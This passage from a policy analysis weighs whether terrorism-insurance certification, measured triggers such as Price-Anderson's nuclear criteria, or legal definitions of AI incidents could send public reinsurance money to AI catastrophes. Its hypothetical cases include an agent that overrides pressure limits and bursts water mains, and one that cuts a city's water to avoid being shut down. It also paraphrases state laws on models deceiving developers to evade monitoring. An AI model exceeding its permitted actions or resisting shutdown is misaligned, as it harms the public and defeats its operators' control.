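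The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, made the declaration on 16 December. He did so after advice from "relevant agencies" and consultation with the Minister for Home Affairs, according to the Australian Treasury's *Commonwealth overrules exclusion clauses for Bondi attack insurance claims* (2025). The legal instrument is very short. *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance (Declared Terrorist Incident—Bondi Beach) Declaration 2025* (Chalmers, 2025) identifies the shooting by its place and date and declares it a terrorist incident. It includes no evidence about the attack, account of its motive or estimate of losses. An earlier Treasurer took about a month to make a similar declaration after the Lindt Café siege in Sydney in December 2014.

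In the United States, certification does not extend terrorism cover to a business that declined it. In Australia, the declaration cancels terrorism exclusions in eligible policies for commercial property, business interruption and public liability. Insurers then pay under the other terms of the policy and can claim on the public pool, which has a A$10 billion federal government guarantee. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Declaration of terrorism incident* (2025) welcomed the decision and its effect on exclusions.

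A declaration like Australia's could bring AI losses back into policies that exclude them, which a backstop alone cannot do. But insurers might then have to pay claims they had charged no premium for, and they would need to know in advance what share the public pool would cover.

Australia can also limit payments after a very large attack by applying a "reduction percentage". The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation's *Bondi Beach attack declared a terrorism incident* (2025) confirmed that the percentage for the Bondi attack was zero, so insurers' eligible liabilities were not reduced.

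### Events that a technical agency can measure

The same Australian corporation runs a reinsurance pool for cyclone damage, which doesn't require anyone to judge a motive. The Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather service, determines when a cyclone begins and ends. It classes a storm as a tropical cyclone when sustained winds near the centre reach at least 63 kilometres an hour and meet its other criteria. The pool covers eligible losses from the start of the cyclone until 48 hours after its end. Insurers recover what they have paid, so the weather measurements determine which losses qualify but not how much the pool pays. This avoids one form of basis risk, because the pool pays nothing for a storm that causes no damage.

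American nuclear law uses measurements for a narrower purpose. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can find that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The finding removes some of the legal obstacles victims face when they sue, but it does not release insurance money.

The accident must pass two tests, which the Commission turned into numerical criteria in 1968. The current version is in *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. An accident meets Criterion I if anyone offsite received, could have received or might receive a radiation dose above 20 rems to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid and most other organs, or 60 to the skin. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of biological effect. An accident can also meet Criterion I by contaminating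 at least 100 square metres of offsite property. For beta or gamma radiation, the level is 4 millirads an hour, or ten times that on adjoining land that the operator owns or leases.

Criterion II concerns the harm done offsite. Any one of these findings is enough:

- Five or more people died or went to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffered at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffered at least $5 million.
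- At least 50 people each suffered $5,000 or more of damage, with a total of at least $1 million.

The financial tests also count losses that the Commission expects to occur. They include the cost of reasonable steps to avoid radiation, such as leaving the area.

The Commission meant the radiation levels to show that something exceptional had happened, not to mark the dose at which people fall ill. It also set them low enough that an accident would be "extremely unlikely" to cause the required damage without exceeding them, though Three Mile Island cast doubt on that assumption.

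### Three Mile Island falls short

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania suffered heavy damage and began to release radioactive material. The governor advised some people within five miles to leave. In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began considering whether the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". It noted that the accident was the most serious so far at a licensed American plant and that people had already sued.

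A panel of Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff gathered data, held a public hearing in nearby Harrisburg and reported on 31 December 1979. The Commission's *Determination* (1980) followed on 16 April, more than a year after the accident. The rules treat an event as not extraordinary if the Commission makes no finding within 90 days of a public notice, but the Commission can extend that deadline, and it took almost nine months after the notice to make this finding.

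Criterion I includes people who "could have been" exposed, so as well as measuring the radiation, the panel calculated doses for three hypothetical cases. In the first, people stood wherever instruments had recorded the highest doses, even where nobody was known to have been. In the second, someone stayed outdoors just beyond the plant's boundary throughout the releases. In the third, someone kept moving to stay in the area of highest radiation. The panel also added a large margin for measurement error and did not correct for the dosimeters' tendency to read too high.

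Even with those assumptions, the results were well below the criteria. The highest whole-body dose that the panel projected from measurements was about 1.4 rems, against the 20 required, and the highest skin dose was about 9 rems, against 60. The panel's separate estimates, based on how much material had escaped, were 4 to 25 times too low to qualify. The largest dose anyone actually received was probably about 0.075 rems. Ground contamination also fell short on every measure.

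Lawyers for people suing over the accident argued that the panel had left out a more vulnerable person, a small child at the boundary who could have received a thyroid dose above the limit by moving to stay downwind throughout the 43 days of iodine releases. The panel thought it "inconceivable" that an infant had been anywhere near the boundary, and the Commission agreed. The Commission had accepted the assumption of an adult who moved with the radiation to show that no real person could have received a substantial dose, but it would not use a similarly unrealistic assumption about a child to reach the opposite result.

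The Commission also treated the numerical levels as approximate, because measurements of radiation carry large errors. It was willing to find Criterion I satisfied if a reasonable scenario produced doses in the general range of the levels, for example tens of rems. An extreme scenario that only just reached the range would not be enough, so the Commission had to judge which scenarios were realistic before it could apply the levels.

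The Commission made no finding on Criterion II. The panel had struggled to put a value on mental distress, lower house prices and lost business, and the Commission doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that did not come from a substantial release of radiation. An accident must pass both tests, so failing the first was enough to rule this one out. Yet by October 2000, payments for damages and expenses had passed $70 million, mostly for the evacuation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That is more than 14 times the $5 million in Criterion II.

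### What the finding changed for claimants

The people suing could still seek compensation from the combined system of private insurance, contributions from electricity companies and government indemnity, which could pay up to $560 million whether or not the accident was extraordinary. But they had to sue under ordinary state and federal law, and the defendants kept all their usual defences.

With a positive finding, claimants would not have had to prove that anyone had been negligent. Defendants could not have argued that a claimant had contributed to the injury, and claimants would have had longer to sue. They would still have had to prove that they were harmed, that the accident caused the harm and how much it cost them. Proving the cause might well have remained the main difficulty for someone who blamed an illness on radiation from the plant.

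The Commission acknowledged that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense and promised to review its criteria. The campaign group Public Citizen and an allied project had already petitioned for a change in July 1979 on behalf of five local residents. In 1985 the Commission proposed three alternative sets of criteria with lower radiation thresholds. Two of them replaced estimates of property damage with facts that officials could establish sooner, such as how many people had left their homes or lost their jobs. The third dropped the separate damage test and relied on radiation or contamination severe enough to make injury or damage likely.

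Eight of the ten commenters who took a position on changing the criteria opposed it, including several who spoke for electricity companies. In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew the proposals and kept the existing numbers. It concluded that the law required separate findings on radiation and damage, and that experts could now estimate financial losses in reasonable time. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticised the Commission for taking so long to answer the petition.

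### Judging a motive or taking a measurement

An official certifying terrorism needs evidence of who carried out the attack, what they or their organisation wanted and, in Britain, how the attackers were connected to the organisation. Police and intelligence agencies probably hold much of that evidence, and some of it may be secret. A minister who trusts their advice can decide within days, as Chalmers did, but insurers may be unable to check the reasoning. If investigators cannot identify the attackers, the official may have to infer the motive from the attack.

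A measured trigger avoids those questions but requires more preparation. Before the disaster, someone has to choose the quantity, set the level, specify where and over what period to measure it, and arrange for instruments to record it. Australia's weather bureau can identify a cyclone quickly because it tracks storms every day. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its levels ready but still had to reconstruct the doses and decide whose exposure to count. The quantity must also track the losses the scheme is meant to address. The first test at Three Mile Island measured radiation, but most of the money went on evacuating people.

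## Would a terrorism trigger pay for an AI catastrophe?

The American terrorism programme would pay for an AI catastrophe only if people had caused it in order to coerce the American public or the US government. Six hypothetical cases show how much this condition excludes. In each case, insured losses in the United States exceed $1 billion, so the result doesn't depend on the certification floor or the program trigger.

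- **Case A, the faulty update:** A developer updates a widely used model. Within hours, agents built on it stop working or corrupt records at 20,000 companies.
- **Case B, the ransomware campaign:** A criminal gang sets AI agents to break into 3,000 companies, lock their data and negotiate the ransoms.
- **Case C, the grid attack:** Hackers backed by a foreign state use a model to find flaws in power-grid software, then black out three states for five days.
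- **Case D, the assisted bombing:** Terrorists who want to change American foreign policy plan an attack with a model's help and bomb a rail terminal.
- **Case E, the runaway agent:** A water company tells an agent to cut pumping costs. The agent overrides the pressure limits, which nobody told it to do, and bursts water mains across a city.
- **Case F, the bad advice:** Over two years, a model gives users wrong advice about combining medicines, and thousands fall ill.

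The table applies TRIA's main tests to each case.

| Case | Violent or dangerous act? | Committed by individuals? | Meant to coerce the US public or government? | Could the secretary certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Faulty update | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |
| B. Ransomware campaign | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| C. Grid attack | Yes | Yes | Depends on the aim | Possibly |
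| D. Assisted bombing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E. Runaway agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| F. Bad advice | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No |

### Accidents and crimes for money

The faulty update would not trigger the programme because nobody meant to coerce anyone. It is less clear whether it would pass the other tests. Someone at the developer approved the update, which may count as a human act, and the secretary might accept that corrupting records endangers property. The Federal Insurance Office describes the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which followed a faulty update to security software, as a "near miss" for the economy. A similar accident, even one ten times as large, would still be outside the programme.

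In the ransomware campaign, AI agents break into the systems, but people choose the aim and collect the money. The secretary could therefore treat the agents as tools and the gang's members as the individuals who committed the act. If the gang locked hospital systems, the act would also be dangerous to life. However, the gang coerces its victims to get their money and isn't trying to influence the public or the government. If it also demanded the release of a prisoner, the attack might qualify as terrorism.

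Ransomware is also common enough that counting it as terrorism would change the programme's purpose. Insurers told the Treasury that they paid $139 million in ransoms on 2,198 claims in 2025.

Like the faulty update, the bad advice plainly fails the coercion test. The secretary would also struggle to identify a single "act" in two years of separate conversations. Even if the secretary found one, the payment rules would suit it badly, because each insurer's deductible resets every calendar year. An insurer with a $200 million deductible would recover $80 million on $300 million of losses in one year, but nothing if the same losses fell evenly across two years.

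### Attacks by states and terrorists

The grid attack is the hardest case to decide. It endangers life and infrastructure, and the hackers are individuals even if a government pays them. The bar on acts of war does not apply unless Congress has declared war. The attack would meet the definition if the hackers meant to make the U.S. government lift sanctions, but probably would not if they meant only to test their own abilities.

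An attack on another country can also spread to the United States. The Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes how Russian military intelligence launched the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian tax software. The malware spread worldwide and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. American companies suffered heavily, but an attack aimed at Ukraine would not obviously be an attempt to coerce Americans.

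Certifying the grid attack might release little money. TRIA reimburses insurers for what their policies cover, and it does not cancel exclusions that apply whatever the cause. GAO found that some cyber insurers exclude losses from power or telecommunications failures outside the policyholder's control. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, introduced exclusions for cyber war. An insurer might therefore owe nothing to a factory that lost five days' production in the blackout, so TRIA would have nothing to reimburse.

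The assisted bombing qualifies easily. Certification under TRIA does not depend on how attackers planned an act or what tools they used, so the secretary would not need to know that AI was involved. The programme would treat the damage to the terminal and the injuries to its workers like those from any other bombing.

AI might matter later, if victims sued the AI's developer for helping the bombers. The developer's insurer could perhaps seek federal money for claims under a general liability policy, which belongs to an eligible line, but not for claims under professional liability insurance. Liability claims could be substantial, since the Federal Insurance Office cites an estimate that they made up 12 percent of insured losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001.

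If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon instead of a bomb, the attack would also meet the definition, but losses could exceed the programme's $100 billion cap. The Federal Insurance Office cites modelled losses as high as $625 billion for nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological terrorism. Many commercial policies would exclude the damage anyway.

### Can an AI agent be an "individual"?

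The runaway agent fails two tests. The first is that "an individual or individuals" must have committed the act. In ordinary legal usage, an individual is a human being. A federal appeals court applied that meaning in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) when it held that an AI system could not be an inventor, because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an individual. TRIA is a different statute, but nothing in it suggests that Congress meant the word more broadly.

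The secretary could not meet the definition of terrorism by attributing the act to a human behind the agent, such as the manager who set the target or the engineer who connected it to the pumps, because neither of them meant to coerce anyone. Congress could not solve this by adding AI systems to the definition, because the agent's objective was only to save money.

The word "individual" would decide the result only in a stranger case. Suppose the agent cut off the city's water to stop officials from shutting it down. That would be a loss of control over AI, one of the extreme risks that Trout and colleagues want a public layer to absorb. The agent's conduct might then count as an attempt to influence the government by coercion, and the main obstacle to certification would be the lack of a human attacker. A secretary who read "individual" broadly enough to include an AI agent could certify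 the event, and no court could overturn the decision. But insurers could hardly price their policies on that chance.

### Why auditors doubt that large cyberattacks would qualify

GAO reached similar conclusions about cyberattacks in general. It gives three reasons why the secretary might be unable to certify even a catastrophic one.

An attack may not count as violent or dangerous. The 2014 hack that damaged a blast furnace at a German steel mill probably would, but stealing data or overloading a website might not.

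The attackers may not be trying to coerce the American public or government. Many want only money, and some want to pressure a company. GAO cites North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which, together with threats of violence, led the studio to limit a film's release. Treasury officials also told GAO that there might be too little evidence to establish an attacker's purpose.

The damage may not occur in the United States. Insurance specialists gave GAO the example of an attack on an American company's server overseas. The same difficulty could arise with AI. If attackers disabled an Irish data centre running a model that a company in Ohio relied on, the company would lose income in Ohio, but the damaged equipment would be in Ireland.

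These reasons are persuasive because they come mainly from the wording of the Act, even though no secretary has ruled on a cyberattack. They do not show that every large attack would fail certification. GAO repeated them in a September 2025 statement to Congress, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), which drew on the 2022 report and adds no separate evidence on certification.

In 2022 GAO also recommended that the Federal Insurance Office and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks on critical infrastructure called for a federal insurance response. Both agencies agreed, but they had not finished the assessment by September 2025, and Naamane reported that the Treasury had given no completion date.

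### What the Treasury reported in June 2026

In its June 2026 report on the terrorism programme, the Federal Insurance Office distinguishes cyberattacks that the secretary might certify from everyday incidents, such as ordinary ransomware, and from cyber catastrophes. It lists the growing use of AI tools as one possible source of catastrophe and accepts that a catastrophe need not be malicious. The office is still considering which losses would fall outside TRIA, and concludes that cyber risk needs further evaluation, particularly for catastrophic events.

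Judging by its figures, insurers seem to regard terrorism as a small part of cyber risk. In policies that cover only cyber losses, the share of the premium charged for terrorism fell from 7 percent in 2023 to 3 percent in 2025. Insurers could owe at most $1.9 trillion under all the cyber policies they reported, compared with $159 trillion under eligible property policies. Even so, cyber losses could easily be large enough to involve the government.

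The office modelled three cyberattacks to estimate how much insurers could lose. In one, a group compromises a leading email provider and encrypts its customers' data. Losses to 23 small insurers would reach $51.6 million in a year so severe that it is expected only once in 20 years, and more than $1.7 billion in one expected only once in 1,000 years. If the secretary certified such attacks, losses would exceed the $200 million program trigger at least once every 20 to 50 years.

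Almost half of those losses are extortion payments. The model assumes that the attackers are terrorists. In a real attack, though, ransom demands on that scale would suggest that the attackers wanted money, which would make the attack harder to certify as terrorism.

Another model avoids that problem. In its scenario, attackers break into a certificate authority, which issues the digital certificates computers use to verify each other's identity, and cancel huge numbers of them. Websites and company networks can no longer verify one another. Losses to 13 larger insurers reach $13.9 billion in the 1-in-1,000-year case, none of it from ransoms. If an employee or an AI agent cancelled the certificates by mistake, the damage could be similar, but TRIA would pay nothing.

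### The imagined attack on Ashburn

U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes the Ashburn exercise, the Treasury's most detailed test of the programme. In the scenario, terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 metres above Ashburn, with the force of 10 tons of TNT. The explosion damages everything within 500 metres, including 11 data centres and a power substation. Insurers had to assume that 40 percent of the workers they covered in that area died.

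At the same moment, the group activates malware it has already planted at a large cloud provider. Each insurer chose the provider whose failure would cost it most. All of the provider's American services stop. A quarter of them return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, another after three days and the last after a week.

Most of the cyber loss comes from contingent business interruption, the income a business loses when a supplier fails. The table gives insurers' estimates, which exclude ransoms, legal liability and regulatory fines.

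| | Property and workers' compensation | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Total insured loss | $1.59 billion | $12.90 billion |
| Paid by insurers within their deductibles | $0.96 billion | $4.02 billion |
| Paid by private reinsurers within those deductibles | $0.13 billion | $3.41 billion |
| Paid by the government | $0.39 billion | $4.37 billion |
| Paid by insurers and private reinsurers above the deductibles | $0.10 billion | $1.10 billion |

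The cyber losses are about eight times the physical ones, even though the attack flattens buildings and kills many people. The government would later collect about $6.8 billion through surcharges on commercial policies to recover the $4.8 billion it paid.

The scenario also leaves out nearly everything that could make certification difficult. The attackers blow up an aircraft, belong to a group with no links to a state, claim responsibility and ask for no ransom. The secretary certifies the attack quickly. The U.S. Treasury told insurers to assume that exclusions for infrastructure failures did not apply. These assumptions are reasonable for testing the payment rules, but the estimates do not measure how likely the programme is to pay after a real cyberattack.

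If a faulty AI update had shut down the same cloud provider for the same week, businesses would have lost about the same amount of income. Insurers might have owed nearly as much on their cyber policies, depending on how those policies treat accidents, but the government would have paid none of it.

### The dispute over a separate cyber backstop

Several organisations want to fill part of this gap with a separate law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) outlined one in a comment to the Treasury in May 2026. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026) argues that the government should drop certification and pay when insured cyber losses across the industry pass a set total. Insurers would bear losses up to a retention and a small share of losses above it. The government would cap its payments and recover them afterwards through surcharges. Insurers would also have to share anonymised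 data on attacks.

FDD bases its argument on how many businesses use the same technology. Three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate cloud infrastructure. One flaw can therefore produce many claims at once, as it can with widely used AI models. Reinsurers cannot spread the risk much better than insurers can, because every insurer they cover has the same problem. FDD thinks AI is making this worse, since a model that finds one exploitable flaw could expose thousands of organisations before they can fix it.

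AEGIS, a mutual insurer for energy companies, also told the Treasury that it favoured a separate backstop because TRIA is poorly suited to broader cyber losses. BOMA, which represents owners and managers of commercial buildings, preferred a separate law over changes to TRIA. Its members depend on terrorism cover, so they may also worry that a debate about cyber risk would delay TRIA's renewal.

Other groups told the Treasury that the case was premature, or pointed to private solutions. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, sees no general shortage of cyber insurance like that of terrorism cover after 2001. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) accepts that very large cyber events are hard to model and insure, but says the private market is mostly handling them. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies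 (NAMIC) distinguishes an event with a small cyber element from a large one involving foreign governments.

Market figures support NAIC on the narrow question of whether companies can buy cover. Total American cyber premiums fell by about 7 percent in 2024, largely because prices fell, and a shortage would usually raise prices. Premiums grew by nearly 11 percent in 2025, with more policies in force. FDD points out that American insurers paid only about $3 billion of cyber claims in 2023, while a White House estimate put the cost of malicious cyber activity at already $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. But much of that gap exists because companies don't buy insurance or buy too little, and a backstop would help only if it made cover cheaper or better.

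The figures are weaker evidence of how the market would handle an extreme event. Insurers may be selling many policies because they have excluded the losses they fear most. In 2022, GAO found that insurers were lowering their limits and excluding war and infrastructure failures. FDD's case is therefore stronger on whether insurers could cover a catastrophe than on whether businesses can find a policy today. No cyber event on that scale has yet tested the market.

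Congress has so far concentrated on renewing TRIA. The Senate passed its extension by unanimous consent on 28 September 2026 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but regarded cyber risk as unresolved (Recamara 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (Hermann) lists certification deadlines and a higher floor in the House bill, but no broader definition of terrorism.

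### How much of the AI problem would it cover?

FDD's scheme would fit the ransomware campaign best. Cyber policies commonly cover ransomware, and the government would pay once losses were high enough, regardless of the gang's motive or how much of the work its AI agents did.

The faulty update might qualify in part. FDD lists a single piece of faulty code among the events that could bring down millions of systems, so it does not seem to require an attacker. If the update made the model unavailable, insurers might treat it like a cloud outage. If the model kept running but filled in orders wrongly, insurers might argue that no computer system had failed and that the loss was not a cyber loss. FDD would cover only risks that insurers already cover, so any dispute over the policy would extend to the federal scheme.

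Supporters of a cyber backstop disagree about the grid attack. FDD would leave out acts of war, which it thinks insurers cannot model. It wants insurers to keep covering other attacks with some state involvement, but would let them exclude infrastructure failures that substantially disrupt an essential service across an area. A five-day blackout in three states seems to fit that exclusion.

*Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*, from the non-profit Business Executives for National Security (BENS), takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes a pool modelled on Britain's Pool Re to cover cyberattacks that war exclusions leave uninsured. The Federal Insurance Office would only have to establish that a large enough attack had occurred, not reveal where it came from. The grid attack could qualify. The ransomware campaign probably would not, since ordinary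 cyber policies already cover it, and the faulty update would not because it was not an attack.

The assisted bombing would stay under TRIA in either proposal. An attack like the one on Ashburn could fall under both laws, with the terrorism programme covering the buildings and workers and the cyber scheme covering the cloud outage. Congress would need a rule to keep insurers from claiming twice for the same loss or having to meet two deductibles for one attack.

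Neither cyber proposal is likely to cover much of the damage from the runaway agent. Nobody broke into the water company's systems, and GAO notes that cyber policies may exclude physical damage. Mainly property and liability insurers would pay for the burst mains and flooded buildings. The bad advice is even less like a cyber loss, because the model stayed available, no data was stolen, and the people who fell ill would claim against the developer or the businesses that offered them the model.

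## What would count as an AI event?

To cover losses like those from the runaway agent and the bad advice, a government would need a legal definition of an AI event. It could base the definition on the technology involved, what the AI did, the harm that followed, or the lack of human control.

Congress does not appear to have enacted such a definition as of early December 2026. Some states have come closer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union and the OECD, a group of 38 countries, have their own definitions of AI incidents. Insurers have also written definitions to exclude AI from their policies.

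### Naming the technology

Most of the insurers' wording defines AI by how the technology works. The standard version comes from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Many American insurers use the policy forms it drafts. Its *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code.

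That form is one of three that insurers have been able to use since January 2026. They share a definition but remove different cover, as Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

| Form | Cover it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability, the usual policy for claims by outsiders | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
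| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for its liability policies for directors and officers, professionals, and people who manage money for others. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. It also applies to a policyholder's failure to recognise content that someone else made with AI, so a company that fell for a deepfake could lose cover for claims that it should have spotted the fake.

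More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. An insurer with approval does not have to use its exclusion. AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own, and in July Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret the exclusions.

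Insurers' definitions of AI vary a good deal. Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, compared several for the trade publication The Insurer. Berkley's closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system and is so broad that it might cover an ordinary statistical model. Cincinnati Financial's uses similar wording, but an added phrase seems to limit it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual's is circular, defining AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content a tool produces rather than the tool itself.

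A public trigger with such a definition would cover losses in which AI made no unusual contribution. Suppose an electrician asks a chatbot to translate the labels on a wiring diagram, misreads the answer and starts a fire that destroys a shopping centre. The fire arguably arises out of generative AI, though a paper dictionary could have led to the same mistake. Joseph Harrington, writing in the trade magazine Rough Notes, makes a similar point about Berkley's wording by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "computers". A policy that excluded every use of a computer would be almost worthless. If a public backstop instead covered every such use, it would have hardly any limits.

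Limiting the trigger to generative AI would leave out other systems that could do as much damage. A model that forecasts electricity demand doesn't generate text or images, but a bad forecast might contribute to a blackout. An insurer could argue that the forecast is a "response" under Verisk's definition, and the policyholder could argue that it is only a number. Lam told Gale that Verisk chose generative AI because its customers thought it presented unique risks, while companies had used other kinds of AI for decades. That is a reason for an insurer to exclude a new exposure, but it doesn't show that older kinds of AI are too safe to need a backstop.

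The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines three categories of AI, each narrower than the last. The first, an AI model, is defined broadly. A foundation model is an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer.

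To apply this threshold, an official certifying a disaster would need the developer's training records. The threshold would also exclude a specialised model that ran a water system, and any general model whose developer had found a way to train it with less computation than the threshold. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future. It was deciding which companies should have to publish safety plans, and a small company's exemption from that requirement is no reason to refuse payment to its victims' insurers.

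### Listing what the AI did

SB 53 adds a list of behaviours to its technology threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

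- It gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, now uses the same definition and the same numbers. It replaced the version that legislators first passed in 2025. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states count intangible property, and New York specifies that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

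Unlike a definition of the technology, a list of behaviours usefully excludes disasters in which AI was merely present, such as the shopping-centre fire. But this list also excludes most of the six cases. The faulty update and the bad advice involve no weapon, crime or escape. The terrorists in the assisted bombing used a conventional bomb, so the model's help would not count, however expert it was. The grid attack would not count either, because the hackers used a model to find flaws but directed the attack themselves.

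The runaway agent burst a city's water mains, which might be criminal damage if a person did it on purpose, but that crime is not on the list. The agent would qualify only if overriding the pressure limits amounted to evading the water company's control. The company never ordered it to stop, so an official could decide either way.

The list might wrongly include attacks like the ransomware campaign. These would count as unsupervised cyberattacks and extortion if the gang left its agents to work alone, but might not if a gang member approved each break-in and ransom demand, even though the victims would lose the same amount. Criminals will probably automate more of this work as agents improve. The scheme could then receive many claims for ordinary ransomware, which cyber insurers already cover, although legislators meant it for rarer events.

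The comparison with human crimes is also difficult because theft and murder generally depend on what the offender intended. An official would have to decide whether a model can intend anything, or else imagine a human who did the same things and guess what that person intended.

Both states also define a "critical safety incident", which is the event a developer must report. There are four kinds:

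- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or copies them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

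Tampering with a model's weights or losing control of the model counts if even one person is injured. Deception counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. It makes sense to report these events to a regulator, but a reinsurer could not owe anything for a deception that caused no loss.

### Starting from the harm

The OECD's definition concentrates on consequences. As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out, an AI incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

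- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual-property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is similar but stricter. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it covers death, serious harm to health, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible" disruption to critical infrastructure. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

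Both definitions would include the assisted bombing and the bad advice, which California's list leaves out. Neither requires the AI to have malfunctioned. But they would also include the shopping-centre fire, because the electrician's use of a chatbot indirectly led to it. The OECD's definition could even include a copyright dispute. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one, and the OECD's wording would seem to fit if a court found infringement on that scale in another developer's training. Few people would call that a catastrophe, and the cause would be a business decision about what data to use.

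The same definitions may not cover the largest insured losses. In the faulty update, 20,000 companies mainly lose income while their agents are down. Neither list includes lost income, and it is unclear whether corrupted records count as harm to property. The grid attack might not meet the European test for infrastructure, because power returns after five days, which makes the disruption reversible. It could still qualify if the blackout kills someone.

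The OECD has a more demanding category, the "AI disaster". techUK, a technology trade association, reports that the term means a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. This definition matches the everyday meaning of a catastrophe better than a dollar figure does, but it would work badly as a condition for reinsurance, because a rich city with good emergency services could cope with a disaster that bankrupted its insurers.

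### Looking for an absence of human control

A definition based on control would focus on what is newest about AI, the possibility that software causes a disaster through decisions no person made. It would most clearly cover the runaway agent. It would leave out the grid attack and the assisted bombing, because people chose to commit them, and probably the bad advice, because patients decided to follow it.

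The main objection to a test of "meaningful human oversight" is that it could reward the companies that took the least care. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to set drug doses. One pays pharmacists to check every dose and the other checks nothing. If the model makes a subtle error that the pharmacists miss, patients at both hospitals suffer, but the public layer might cover only the hospital that checked nothing.

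The word "meaningful" helps a little, since pharmacists who approve hundreds of doses an hour may not be providing real oversight. But the certifier would have to examine staffing and working habits at every company that suffered a loss, and each company would have a reason to understate how carefully it had supervised the model.

Requiring the AI to have evaded control avoids rewarding neglect, because the company must have had some control for the AI to evade. But it also excludes accidents at companies that never tried to control their agents, even if an unrestricted agent burst the same water mains.

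The table applies wording from each approach to the six cases, leaving aside the size of the loss and how much the AI must have contributed. The fourth column also leaves out California's computing threshold.

| Case | Generative AI, as Verisk defines it | OECD's list of harms | California's list of behaviours | No meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Faulty update | Yes | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
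| B. Ransomware campaign | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| C. Grid attack | Probably | Yes | Probably not | No |
| D. Assisted bombing | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| E. Runaway agent | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
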